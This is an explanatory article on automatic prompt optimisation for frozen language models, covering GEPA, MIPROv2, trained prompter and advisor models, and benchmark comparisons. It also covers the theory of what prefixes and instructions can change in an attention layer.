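# Optimised instructions for frozen language models: when a smaller model matches a larger one

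## Instructions, weights and what it means to close the gap

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a passage as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words (about 3.5 English characters each for the Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*). It then computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The output depends on the numbers inside the model and the text it receives, so developers can adapt a model to a task either by training it further, which changes the numbers, or by leaving the numbers alone and giving it better instructions.

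People used to write those instructions by hand. Since 2022, researchers have built programs that search for good instructions, and some now report that a mid-sized model with an instruction found this way beats a larger model with an ordinary instruction. How much such a result means depends on which scores the researchers compared and which questions they tested the models on.

### Weights, prompts and frozen models

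A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, and the developer's software adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. The weights store whatever the model retains from that text. The leading models now have more than a trillion weights, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*.

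A prompt is the text that a model receives before it answers. In a working product, part of the prompt changes with every request (a customer's question, say) and part stays the same. The fixed part is the system instruction, which the developer writes once and the software places in front of each input. With θ for the weights, p for the instruction and x for the input, the model's output is

y = M_θ(p, x)

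Training changes a model's weights, θ. Prompt optimisation changes the instruction, p, and holds θ fixed. It searches automatically for the instruction that scores best on a task. The worker is the model that receives the instruction and does the task, and the optimiser model writes or revises the instruction. One model can do both jobs, but researchers often use a stronger model as the optimiser. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) uses GPT-5 to revise instructions for two weaker workers, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini.

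A worker is frozen when its weights stay unchanged. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models* (2022), Levine, Dalmedigos and colleagues made an early case for keeping models frozen. They argued that fine-tuning a model on one set of tasks can make it worse at others, while a frozen model keeps all its abilities and a developer can add a new task without retraining for the old ones. Their definition of "frozen" includes methods that train small extra components around the original weights, such as "prompt tuning", which learns a string of numerical vectors rather than words. Such methods need access to the model's internals, which a written instruction does not, so for comparing the two routes it is more useful to call a worker frozen only if text is the only thing that changes.

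### How training changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on example inputs paired with correct outputs, adjusting the weights to make those outputs more probable. Someone has to supply the correct outputs. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their scaled product to W, giving W′ = W + γBA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million for full fine-tuning. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported a 10,000-fold cut in trained parameters on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Thinking Machines later found that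 LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if the developer applies it to all the layers and sets the learning rate properly.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method, so it requires a way to score answers but no example answers to copy. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the training software scores each attempt and subtracts the group's average. The update then makes above-average attempts more probable and below-average ones less probable. A complete attempt together with its score is called a rollout. In one mathematics experiment with a GRPO-like method, Thinking Machines used about 320,000 rollouts, with 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems.

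### Who can update weights, and who chooses not to

All three methods rely on gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the result. A customer cannot compute gradients for a model that runs only on its owner's servers. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, call this the "fine-tuning bottleneck". Outside developers reach GPT-5, Claude or Gemini Pro through an application programming interface (API) that takes in text and returns text, so they cannot use even LoRA.

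The owner can still offer to do the training on a customer's behalf. Anthropic does not currently offer fine-tuning through its Claude API, but invites interested customers to ask. OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, in July it shut out those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and after 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start a new job. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base model. Google Cloud will tune Gemini 3.5 Flash on a customer's examples and host the result. Anyone can download and train an open-weight model, and renting the hardware to do so has become easier. AWS, for example, has extended a hosted service to gpt-oss-120b, several Qwen models and others (*Amazon SageMaker AI now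 supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). A developer who cannot fine-tune a particular model can therefore usually switch to one that allows it.

Many teams that could tune a model's weights do not. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents (systems in which a model uses tools over several steps) for real users. Seventeen used closed models, and 14 did no weight tuning. Two teams said that the models already met their needs. Others objected that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning take a lot of work to set up and that a new model version means repeating the training. Some teams also found that a model upgrade broke workflows and prompts they had fitted to the old version, but rewriting text is less work than retraining.

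A system with frozen weights does not necessarily have an optimised prompt either. In the survey that accompanied the interviews, people had written the prompts in 79% of the deployed systems, alone or with a model's help, and only 9% used an automatic optimiser. These figures are rough, because the sample is small and leans towards the researchers' own networks, but they suggest that most deployed prompts have never been through the kind of search studied in the research literature.

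### Why the score must come from unseen items

A prompt that does well on the questions used to optimise it may do worse on others, so researchers divide their data into three sets. The optimiser reads the worker's failures on the training set and proposes changes to the prompt. The validation set is used to choose among the candidate prompts. Researchers keep the test set out of the search and use it only to compare the starting prompt with the chosen one.

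*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) distinguishes the empirical risk of a prompt p, R̂_S(p), which is its average error on a finite training set S, from its population risk, R(p), which is its expected error on new items of the same kind. The search can only reduce empirical risk, but the user cares about population risk, and with few training items empirical risk is a poor estimate of it.

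In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that their optimised prompts often scored 5% to 20% higher on training items than on test items. By default they used no validation set, arguing that candidate prompts overfit to a similar degree and so keep their ranking. That is a reasonable defence of using training scores to choose a prompt, but not of reporting them as the result. Across 17 runs by Mitra and Mahmud, the average gain was 7.9 percentage points on validation items and 5.2 on test items, and three of the 12 prompts that improved validation scores lowered test scores. When they deliberately included test items in the optimiser's feedback, the score was 95.3%, against 73.4% without them.

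In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested whether memorised answers explain why an optimised prompt gains less on new tasks. An optimiser that reads the training questions can copy their answers into the prompt. They used GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), an optimiser that revises prompts by reading the worker's failures and keeps a varied pool of candidates, on an agent that writes research reports with citations. The agent's score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on 24 validation tasks, but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 test tasks about other topics, which is well under half the gain. Nearly half the words in the winning prompt were an answer key, but the key did not raise the score even on the training questions it covered. Lumer and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to selection. When several candidates each get a noisy score on 24 tasks,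 the top one has probably been lucky, and the luck does not carry over to the test tasks.

A prompt can do well on a clean test set drawn from the same source as the items used to optimise it, and still do badly on harder or slightly different items. *TextReg* (2026) calls this failure prompt distributional overfitting. A developer whose users ask different questions from those in the benchmark should expect performance below the test score.

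### The share of the gap closed

Suppose that a smaller model trails a larger one, and that an optimised instruction makes up some of the distance. The natural measure is the smaller model's gain divided by the original difference:

share closed = (optimised small − plain small) / (plain large − plain small)

If a small model scores 60 points on a test set with a plain prompt and 75 with an optimised one, and a larger model scores 80 with the plain prompt, the share of the gap closed is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A value of 0 means that the optimised prompt did not change the small model's score, 1 means that the small model matched the larger one, more than 1 means that it scored higher, and a negative value means that the optimised prompt lowered its score. These interpretations apply only if the larger model scores higher when both use the plain prompt.

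The ratio is easy to misread when the original difference is small. If the larger model had scored 62 in the example, the same 15-point gain would give a share of 7.5, mostly because the two models were already close. Small test sets make this worse. One worker in Mitra and Mahmud's experiments fell from 53.3% to 50.0% on a 30-problem mathematics test, a difference of one answer. The share is best read alongside the raw scores.

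It also depends on the plain-prompt baseline, the score before optimisation. Yang and colleagues tested one worker on a set of school mathematics problems. It got 34.0% right with no instruction, 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", and 80.2% with their best optimised instruction. The optimiser's contribution is therefore about 46 points if the baseline is no instruction, or about 8 if it is "Let's think step by step". Many papers call the baseline "zero-shot", which strictly means a prompt without worked examples, but usage is loose. The "zero-shot" baseline that Sayana and colleagues used on reasoning tasks was a prompt that a language model had already refined once, given a task definition and a few examples, so it was harder to beat than the label implies.

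Two further terms describe how much a worker can gain. Headroom is the difference between its current score and the highest possible score, so a worker at 95 out of 100 can gain at most five points, however good the instruction. There may also be a capability floor, a level of ability below which a worker gains little because it cannot follow the instruction.

### Three comparisons that headlines confuse

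When a small model is said to beat a large one, the small model usually has optimised instructions and the large one has an ordinary prompt (75 against 80 in the invented example). This is the right comparison for a company that runs the larger model with an ordinary prompt and wants to know whether it could switch to a cheaper one. It is a lopsided comparison of the models themselves, because only the small model's instructions were optimised by a search.

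Optimising the larger model's prompt as well can widen the gap again. If the larger model's score rises to 90 in the example, the small model is 15 points behind, compared with 20 at the start, so most of the apparent catching up disappears. A fair comparison therefore needs a separate prompt search for the larger model. Sayana and colleagues tested a larger worker with optimised instructions, but these came from a system trained on the mid-sized worker, and the researchers note that the larger worker's prompts could be improved further.

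The remaining comparison is between an optimised instruction and a weight update on the same model. For example, a small model might score 75 with its new prompt and 78 after fine-tuning. This comparison tests which method improves the model more and what resources each method needs. *Reflective Prompt Evolution Can Outperform Reinforcement Learning*, the 2025 paper that introduced GEPA, makes a claim of this kind in its title. Even if that claim is true, it doesn't show whether the model with the optimised prompt would match a larger one.

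### From few-shot prompts to optimisers

In 2020 Brown and colleagues showed, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, that GPT-3 could do a new task from a handful of worked examples in its prompt, without any training on that task. Shin and colleagues automated a search over individual prompt tokens the same year, though their method needed the model's gradients. In 2022 Kojima and colleagues found by hand that "Let's think step by step" greatly improved reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues built APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), in which a language model proposes whole instructions and the software keeps those that score best. In 2023 Pryzant and colleagues had a model criticise the current prompt in words and edit it accordingly, Yang and colleagues showed the optimiser model its earlier instructions with their scores, and Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt applied mutation and recombination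 from evolutionary computing. MIPROv2, in 2024, searched for instructions and worked examples together, across programs that call a model several times. GEPA came out in July 2025 and is now the optimiser that researchers most often compare newer methods with. In 2026 Mitra and Mahmud told the optimiser model which answers its last edit fixed and which it broke, while Sayana and colleagues used GRPO to train a prompter policy, a small model that writes instructions for a frozen worker.

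## How an instruction is optimised

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, define the optimisation problem broadly enough to cover changes to both weights and prompts. With the weights held fixed, it becomes

p* = argmax_p E[ μ(M_θ(p, x), m) ], using at most B rollouts

Here m is whatever the scorer needs to judge the output, such as the correct answer or a set of unit tests, and μ is a score between 0 and 1. E is the average over all the inputs the task might produce. B is the budget, which matters because each rollout takes time and money. Without that limit, a search could simply try every prompt on every item.

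Many systems call a model several times, with a different prompt for each call. A question-answering system might search for documents, summarise them, search again and then answer. For such a system, p stands for the whole set of prompts. The scorer usually assesses only the final answer, so you can't tell from a low score which prompt caused the problem. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) calls this the credit assignment challenge. It also describes the proposal challenge, which is that there are far too many possible prompts to test, so the optimiser has to come up with a few good ones.

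MIPROv2, the leading optimiser before GEPA, has a model propose a set of instructions for each step. It also collects worked examples by running the system on training inputs and keeping the runs that score well. It then uses Bayesian optimisation to choose a mix of instructions and examples, predicting from the combinations tried so far which others are likely to do well. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of search can only choose among existing proposals and does not use its results to improve them. GEPA keeps writing new instructions throughout the search.

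### GEPA: rewriting a prompt from its failures

GEPA starts with a plain prompt, the seed, and builds a pool of alternatives to it. The developer supplies training items, validation items and a feedback function, which returns a score together with an explanation in words. The search then runs as follows:

1. Run the seed on every validation item and record each score.
2. Pick a parent from the pool, and pick one of its prompts to revise, taking the system's steps in turn.
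3. Run the parent on three training items. Record its reasoning, its tool calls, its scores and the written feedback.
4. Show these records to the optimiser model along with the current instruction, and ask for a better instruction. The result is the child.
5. Run the child on the same three items. If its average score is no higher than the parent's, discard it. If it is higher, run the child on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
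6. Repeat from step 2 until the rollouts run out, then return the prompt with the highest average validation score.

The written feedback gives the optimiser model details that a bare score of 0 would not, and these details depend on the task. For HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, the feedback function lists the relevant articles that the system has not yet found. For IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys constraints such as "answer only with yes or no", it lists which constraints the answer met and which it broke. For programming tasks, it can pass on the compiler's error messages.

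The optimiser model also has its own fixed prompt, which tells it to find "niche and domain specific factual information" in the records and write it into the instruction, along with any strategy that seems to generalise. This probably explains why the instructions GEPA produces are so detailed and why, as Lumer and colleagues found, they can include answers to the training questions.

The prompt for HotpotQA's second search is a good example of what comes out. The system first searches with the user's question, and a model summarises the results. Another call to the model then writes a new search query. The seed for that call was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version, which it evolved for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, is most of a page long. In shortened form, it instructs the worker as follows:

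- The first search used the original question, so write a query that will find the documents it missed.
- Those documents often concern something broader or connected that the summary mentions and the question does not.
- Do not paraphrase the question or repeat facts that are already in the summary.
- If the summary gives the population of a small civil parish and the question is about the wider region, search for the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

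The seed does not state that an earlier search has already used the question, so repeating it is a reasonable guess for the worker. The longer prompt supplies facts about the system that the worker could not have inferred, however capable it was. GEPA also optimises the other prompts in the pipeline, and the system's test score rose from 38 to 69 points.

GEPA uses most of its rollout budget to check prompts. HotpotQA has 300 validation items, so a child that passes the three-item check uses 306 rollouts (three for the parent, three for the child and 300 for validation), while one that fails uses six. In the experiments with Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, GEPA used 6,871 rollouts on this task, enough for the seed and at most 21 additions to the pool.

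A child can pass the three-item test and still do worse than its parent on the full validation set, as Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) note in *AdaGEPA*. Their variant replaces at most one of the three training items with an item chosen to expose a known weakness of the parent. For the same number of rollouts, it reached higher average validation scores than ordinary GEPA on six benchmarks. They had also tried choosing the whole batch this way, favouring items that the parent got wrong. This often helped early in the search but did not reliably produce a better prompt by the end, perhaps because a revision that fixes three hard cases can break cases that used to work.

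Another optimiser, SkillOpt, is more conservative. According to *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), it limits how many additions, deletions and replacements the optimiser model can make at each step. It accepts an edit only if the edit raises the score on a held-out set above the best so far, and it keeps a record of rejected edits so that the optimiser model is less likely to propose them again.

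### Choosing which prompt to revise

Agrawal and colleagues found that choosing the prompt with the highest average score as the parent tends to leave the search stuck. It finds one improvement, then uses the rest of its budget trying and failing to improve on it. *optimize_anything* (2026), which describes a more general tool built on GEPA, points out that an average also hides which items a prompt handles well.

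For each validation item, GEPA finds the highest score that any prompt has achieved and the prompts that achieved it. It drops a prompt if another does at least as well on every item and better on at least one. It then picks a parent at random from the remaining prompts, with each prompt's probability proportional to the number of items on which it has the top score.

Suppose that the pool contains three prompts and there are four validation items:

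| Prompt | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average | Items with top score | Chance of being the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 3 | 75% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1 | 25% |
| C | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 | dropped | 0% |

Prompt A dominates C because it scores the same on items 1, 3 and 4 and higher on item 2. B has by far the lowest average but survives because it scores highest on item 4. A search that always revised the best prompt would choose A every time. Beam search keeps a fixed number of top prompts. If that number were two, it would keep A and C and lose B, along with whatever in B's instruction helps with item 4.

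Under this rule, a prompt that came a close second on every item could have the highest average score and still never become a parent, although GEPA could return it as the final answer.

To test the rule, Agrawal and colleagues ran three versions of the search that differed only in how they chose parents. They ran each version with Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA, IFBench, HoVer (finding the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim) and PUPA (getting help from an outside model without leaking private information). The average score with the seed prompts was 48.84.

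| Choice of parent | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best prompt | 54.89 | +6.05 |
| Beam search, keeping four prompts | 53.95 | +5.11 |
| GEPA's rule | 61.28 | +12.44 |

GEPA's rule for choosing which prompt to revise scored highest on all four tasks. On IFBench, always revising the best prompt led to a final score of 30.44, lower than the worker's 36.90 with the seed prompt.

A later test found a much smaller advantage. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (Yoo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection rules in one codebase, running each for 100 iterations. GEPA-style selection scored 64.3% on HotpotQA and 69.2% on IFBench, while always choosing the best prompt scored 64.0% and 65.9%. The paper's own rule, which keeps a prompt only if it solves items that the prompts already kept do not, scored higher than both, with 69.3%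 on HotpotQA and 70.0% on IFBench.

Both experiments report only one run of each version, so neither establishes the size of the effect. When Yoo and colleagues changed one setting of their rule from 2 to 1.5, its HotpotQA score fell from 69.3% to 57.0%, and they found no steady trend across the settings they tried. If scores can vary that much between single runs, a lead of a few points could easily be luck. Keeping a varied pool probably helps, but the 6-point advantage in the original ablation may not be typical.

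GEPA also has an optional step called Merge, which combines two prompts from the pool. If one line of descent has improved the search prompt and another has improved the answering prompt, Merge builds a system with both. Across six benchmarks, Merge raised the average score from 65.2 to 66.4 with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it from 54.9 to 52.4 with Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to the timing of Merge, since they used the same settings for both models and Merge works best once the pool contains prompts with different strengths.

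### The prompter policy: training a model to write the prompt

GEPA's optimiser model has the same weights at the end of a search as at the beginning, so everything the search has learned is in the prompts. Sayana and colleagues, at Google Research, train the model that writes them. Their prompter policy is Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, and it writes instructions for a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash. With φ for the prompter's weights, the training tries to maximise

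J(φ) = E[ R(p, x, y) − α D_KL(π_φ ‖ π_ref) ], with p drawn from π_φ(· | c, H)

The prompter, π_φ, reads a task description, c, and a history of earlier attempts, H, and writes a prompt, p. R is the worker's score when it is given that prompt and an input, x, whose correct answer is y. The remaining term penalises the prompter for drifting from π_ref, the same model before training. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its output has drifted, and α sets the weight of the penalty. Such penalties are commonly used to keep a model's writing fluent while it is trained to maximise a reward. Here the size of the penalty made little difference, and the prompts stayed readable.

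If c is empty, the prompter learns one fixed prompt. If c describes a task, a single prompter can in principle learn to write suitable prompts for many tasks. Sayana and colleagues mostly used the method to find a good prompt for each task they trained on, and left its performance on unfamiliar tasks to future work.

A score alone tells the prompter very little. If a prompt earns 0.6, nothing in that number suggests how to reach 0.8. The researchers therefore added a critique model and an experience buffer, which is a store of earlier prompts. Each training step works like this:

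1. The prompter reads a sample from the buffer and writes several new prompts.
2. The worker tries each prompt on a slice of the training data, and its overall score becomes that prompt's reward, r.
3. The critique model compares the worker's answers with the correct ones and describes what went wrong.
4. A prompt enters the buffer, with its reward and critiques, if r ≥ r_max − ε. Here r_max is the highest reward in the current batch and ε is a tolerance that the researchers set.
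5. GRPO updates the prompter's weights, using the rewards from step 2.

Suppose three prompts score 0.60, 0.72 and 0.80, and ε is 0.10. The threshold is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, so the prompts that scored 0.72 and 0.80 are added to the buffer. If ε were 0, only the best prompt would be added. Because r_max is the highest score in the current batch, not in all of training, even a bad batch adds its best prompt. The buffer therefore holds both weak and strong prompts, which Sayana and colleagues want because the prompter can compare them.

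They tested the buffer on two tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. In Dyck Languages, the worker sees a string of brackets and a step-by-step attempt to match them, and it has to find the first mistake. In Disambiguation QA, it has to work out what a pronoun refers to.

| Task | Buffer | Training steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck Languages | No | 195 | 88.68% |
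| Dyck Languages | Yes | 102 | 91.25% |
| Disambiguation QA | No | 180 | 62.5% |
| Disambiguation QA | Yes | 75 | 65.41% |

The improvement in accuracy is too small to mean much. Dyck Languages had fewer than 50 evaluation items and Disambiguation QA had even fewer, so a gain of under three points amounts to about one question. The reduction in training steps is more convincing, though the overall saving must be smaller because the critique model adds calls of its own. The buffer is also not essential to the method. The researchers left it out for Web of Lies, a logic puzzle, and for customer-service tasks, where their prompts still beat GEPA's.

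Sayana and colleagues publish the Dyck Languages prompts from three points in training, during which accuracy rose from 63% to 91%. The standard way to match brackets is to keep a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its partner arrives. The starting prompt describes this method and instructs the worker to compare its own stack with each numbered "thought" in the record. The prompt from step 50 specifies that bracket i, counting from zero, goes with thought i + 3, because the first two thoughts are preliminaries. The prompt from step 120 focuses on the risk that the record may refer to a bracket that isn't in the string. It instructs the worker to go back to the original string for every character and "not rely on the characters mentioned in the individual 'thoughts'".

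Training added precision about how to line up the two sequences, and a good deal of repetition at the point where the worker kept going wrong. The researchers describe this as a change from a passive evaluator to an active simulator. That seems too strong, since the starting prompt already told the worker to simulate the matching and to check that each thought used the right character.

### Advisor Models: new advice for every input

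GEPA and the prompter policy, as Google's researchers used it, both produce a fixed instruction that the worker receives with every input. An instruction can also depend on the input. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model, the advisor, to read each input and write advice about it, which the software adds to the worker's prompt. The output changes from M_θ(p, x), where p is always the same, to M_θ(a_φ(x), x), where a_φ(x) is the advice for x. GRPO trains the advisor, using the score of the worker's final answer as the reward.

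One of their tests involved writing reviews for five users, each with a preferred length that the prompt did not reveal. The reward was

1 / (1 + |actual length − preferred length| / preferred length)

so a review of exactly the right length earned 1, and one that was twice as long as the user wanted earned 0.5. A user called Matei wanted ten words. Before training, the advisor recommended 500 to 600 words for Matei, and afterwards 8 to 10. For Alex, who wanted 1,000 words, the advice went from three or four sentences to a 1,000-word review.

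In this test, the advisor essentially learned a list of names and lengths, stored in its weights. A fixed prompt could hold the same list if the optimiser could discover it, so Asawa and colleagues repeated the test with 100 users and compared the advisor with a fixed prompt that contained every user's true preference. The worker, GPT-4o mini, scored 0.62 without help, 0.63 with the full list and 0.85 with the trained advisor. The full list was not enough because the worker still had to find the relevant line and act on it, whereas the advisor gave it only the line it needed.

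The basic arrangement has two variants:

- **Advice on a draft.** The worker makes an attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the worker revises. Asawa and colleagues found that this worked better on tax calculations, since checking an answer is easier than anticipating every difficulty. It also means running the worker twice.
- **Advice during a task.** On software repairs, the advisor gave new guidance after every five actions by the worker. The reward was 0 for a failed repair and between 0.5 and 1 for a successful one, with more for finishing in fewer steps. For one bug, the untrained advisor had written a four-part plan with a guess at the fix. After training, it suggested a single command to search the code for the word "statistics".

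The researchers also tried letting the worker decide when to ask for advice. It hardly ever did.

In one ablation, on the tax task, GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% right alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one, so adding the advisor lowered accuracy until it was trained. A second ablation, on the review test, removed a hint to think about length from the advisor's own prompt. After five passes through the training data, the advisor reached a reward of 0.749 without the hint and 0.941 with it, but by 20 passes the advisor without the hint had caught up. The hint sped up training but was not necessary, at least for a preference as simple as length.

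Both the prompter policy and Advisor Models update weights, but not the worker's. To use either, a developer needs a small model that can be trained and the hardware to train it. The worker can stay behind an API, because the training uses only its answers. GEPA and MIPROv2 involve no training.

Training an advisor also takes many calls to the worker. In an example from Asawa and colleagues, 200 training items, 20 passes and eight samples per item come to 32,000 calls, whereas GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per task with Qwen3 8B. A developer can delete Google's prompter once it has produced a good fixed prompt, but an advisor has to keep running and adds a model call to every request.

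### Optimisers that change more than the prompt

Some newer optimisers give the whole search to a coding agent. *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cisco system in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs the optimisation loop. After each evaluation, one agent traces the failures to particular steps of the pipeline and groups them. The optimiser then proposes a change aimed at the largest group, and a separate agent checks that the change does not leak test data or tamper with the scoring.

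Useful edits can be simple, as their HotpotQA run with GPT-4.1 Mini shows. The analysis found 13 answers that were too wordy, 8 cases where the worker declined to answer and 17 wrong answers. Adding a rule to keep answers short raised the validation score from 39.2% to 65.7%, and adding a rule to always answer raised it to 70.3%. The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected text exactly, so a correct answer inside a full sentence scores nothing. Most of the improvement therefore came from putting answers in the right form, not from better research or reasoning.

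The larger difference between FAPO and GEPA is that FAPO can change the pipeline when prompt edits stop helping. Kassianik and colleagues compared the two on six benchmarks with three workers. FAPO won 15 of the 18 comparisons, and its average lead across all 18 was 14.1 points. On HoVer it added rounds of searching, and on IFBench it added ordinary code that forces answers to obey the constraints. Its average lead on those two benchmarks was 33.8 points. In the other 12 comparisons it changed only prompts and won nine, with an average lead of 4.3 points across the 12. The researchers credit that smaller lead to Claude Code's longer reasoning about failures.

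CoCoEvolve, an optimiser by Yoo and colleagues at Snowflake, goes further in the same direction. Its coding agent can look up any earlier attempt and test a change on the live system before submitting it. On a benchmark of questions about payment data, GEPA improved the instructions but left in place a tool that calculated one fee at a time. For one question, the worker called the tool 26 times, added up the results itself and got 19.51 instead of 19.36. CoCoEvolve wrote a database procedure to do the calculation, and reached 91.3% accuracy on the test questions, compared with 39.3% for GEPA. A large part of that difference comes from new code, so it is weak evidence of how much a better instruction can improve a frozen worker.

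## Theory: what an instruction can and cannot change in a frozen model

When a model's weights and the surrounding code stay fixed, an instruction can affect the model only by adding tokens to its input. How much those tokens can affect the model's output depends on attention, the part of the network that carries information from one token to another.

### Adding one token to an attention head

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. In an attention layer, three learned matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares each token's query with its own key and those of earlier tokens, and converts each match into a positive score. It then divides the scores by their total to get weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. For the word "it", for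 example, the largest weight might go to the noun the word refers to. Each layer has several heads, which do this calculation in parallel with different matrices. A small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each token separately.

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) worked out how putting something in front of the input changes this calculation. They studied prefix-tuning, which learns a few vectors and inserts them ahead of the input at every layer. A written instruction's vectors have to come from real words, so it can do no more than a learned prefix, and any limit on prefixes also applies to instructions.

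Suppose one head processes three input tokens and a developer adds one prefix token. The values here are single numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Prefix | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | |
| Value | 100 | 10 | 20 | 40 | |
| Weight without the prefix | none | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 16 |
| Weight with the prefix | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 58 |

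Write α for the weight on the prefix, v₀ for its value, A_j for the original weight on input token j, and t for the original output. Then the new weights and output are

A′_j = (1 − α) A_j

t′ = α v₀ + (1 − α) t

In the example, α is 10/20 = 0.5, so the output is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 16 = 58. The prefix increases the total that the layer divides by but does not change the other scores, so the input tokens keep their ratio of 6:3:1. The value v₀ is also the same for every input, and the input affects only how much of v₀ goes into the mix.

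Training can change the matrices and therefore the scores. If it reversed the scores to 1, 3 and 6, most of the weight would be on token 3 and the output without a prefix would be 31. No prefix can reverse the scores within this head. A longer prefix adds several fixed values, which different inputs could in principle mix differently, but Petrov and colleagues found that the mix hardly varied in the prefixes they examined.

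The argument assumes that the instruction comes before the input. If it comes after, its vectors in the later layers depend on the input. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether this makes the instruction more powerful.

### What changes in deeper networks

After the first layer, each input token's vector contains some of the prefix, so the prefix can change how the next layer distributes its attention. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. The prefix adds a constant to the second layer's attention scores, plus one term that depends on the attending token and another that depends on the token it attends to. An instruction could therefore make every number in the input more prominent. In this simplified network, however, only a weight update could create a new relationship between pairs of tokens, such as linking each number to its duplicate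 elsewhere in the input.

The limit is harder to see in real models, which have dozens of layers with MLPs between them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Prefix-Tuning+* that prefix-tuning changed the attention patterns of LLaMA2-7B-Chat substantially but still performed worse than LoRA. They attribute this to the trade-off in α, where a long prefix takes weight away from the input and a short one has little influence on a long input. The single-layer result therefore explains well how an instruction acts, but it doesn't establish a limit for a large model.

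### Bringing out a skill and teaching a new one

Petrov and colleagues tested the practical consequences on very small transformers. They trained a single-layer, single-head model to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. Prefix-tuning scored 0% on the same task, because the head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first and the prefix could not reverse that.

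The researchers trained another model on an equal mix of four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A single prefix vector raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. They suggest that the model computes all four answers in parallel and that the prefix selects one by adding a fixed offset to the model's activations.

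A deeper model with the same training could also combine its skills. With a prefix of 12 vectors, it reached 93% on sorting the digits and then adding one, a task that was not in its training, but only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. A lack of parameters in the prefix does not fully explain this failure, because LoRA learned the counting task with 92% accuracy in a four-layer model, using the same number of parameters as a prefix that scored 0%.

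These results support the claim that prompts bring out existing skills more readily than they teach new ones, but only for toy models. A model trained on a large part of the internet has so many skills to combine that it is hard to name a task that uses none of them.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion through a statistical argument. It treats a pretrained model as an ideal predictor that starts with a probability for each task in its training data and updates those probabilities as it reads. A prompt is then evidence about which task the model faces. If the target is a single task that the training data covered, some prompt will identify it well enough for near-perfect prediction, though that prompt may have to be long.

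They tested this with coin flips. The networks trained on coins of every possible bias. After h heads in n flips of such a coin, the ideal predictor puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (h + 1)/(n + 2). To adapt this predictor to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a developer could prefix the sequence with eight flips, one of them heads, since 2/10 = 0.2. A prefix of 98 flips with 19 heads also gives 0.2, but later flips will shift that estimate much less.

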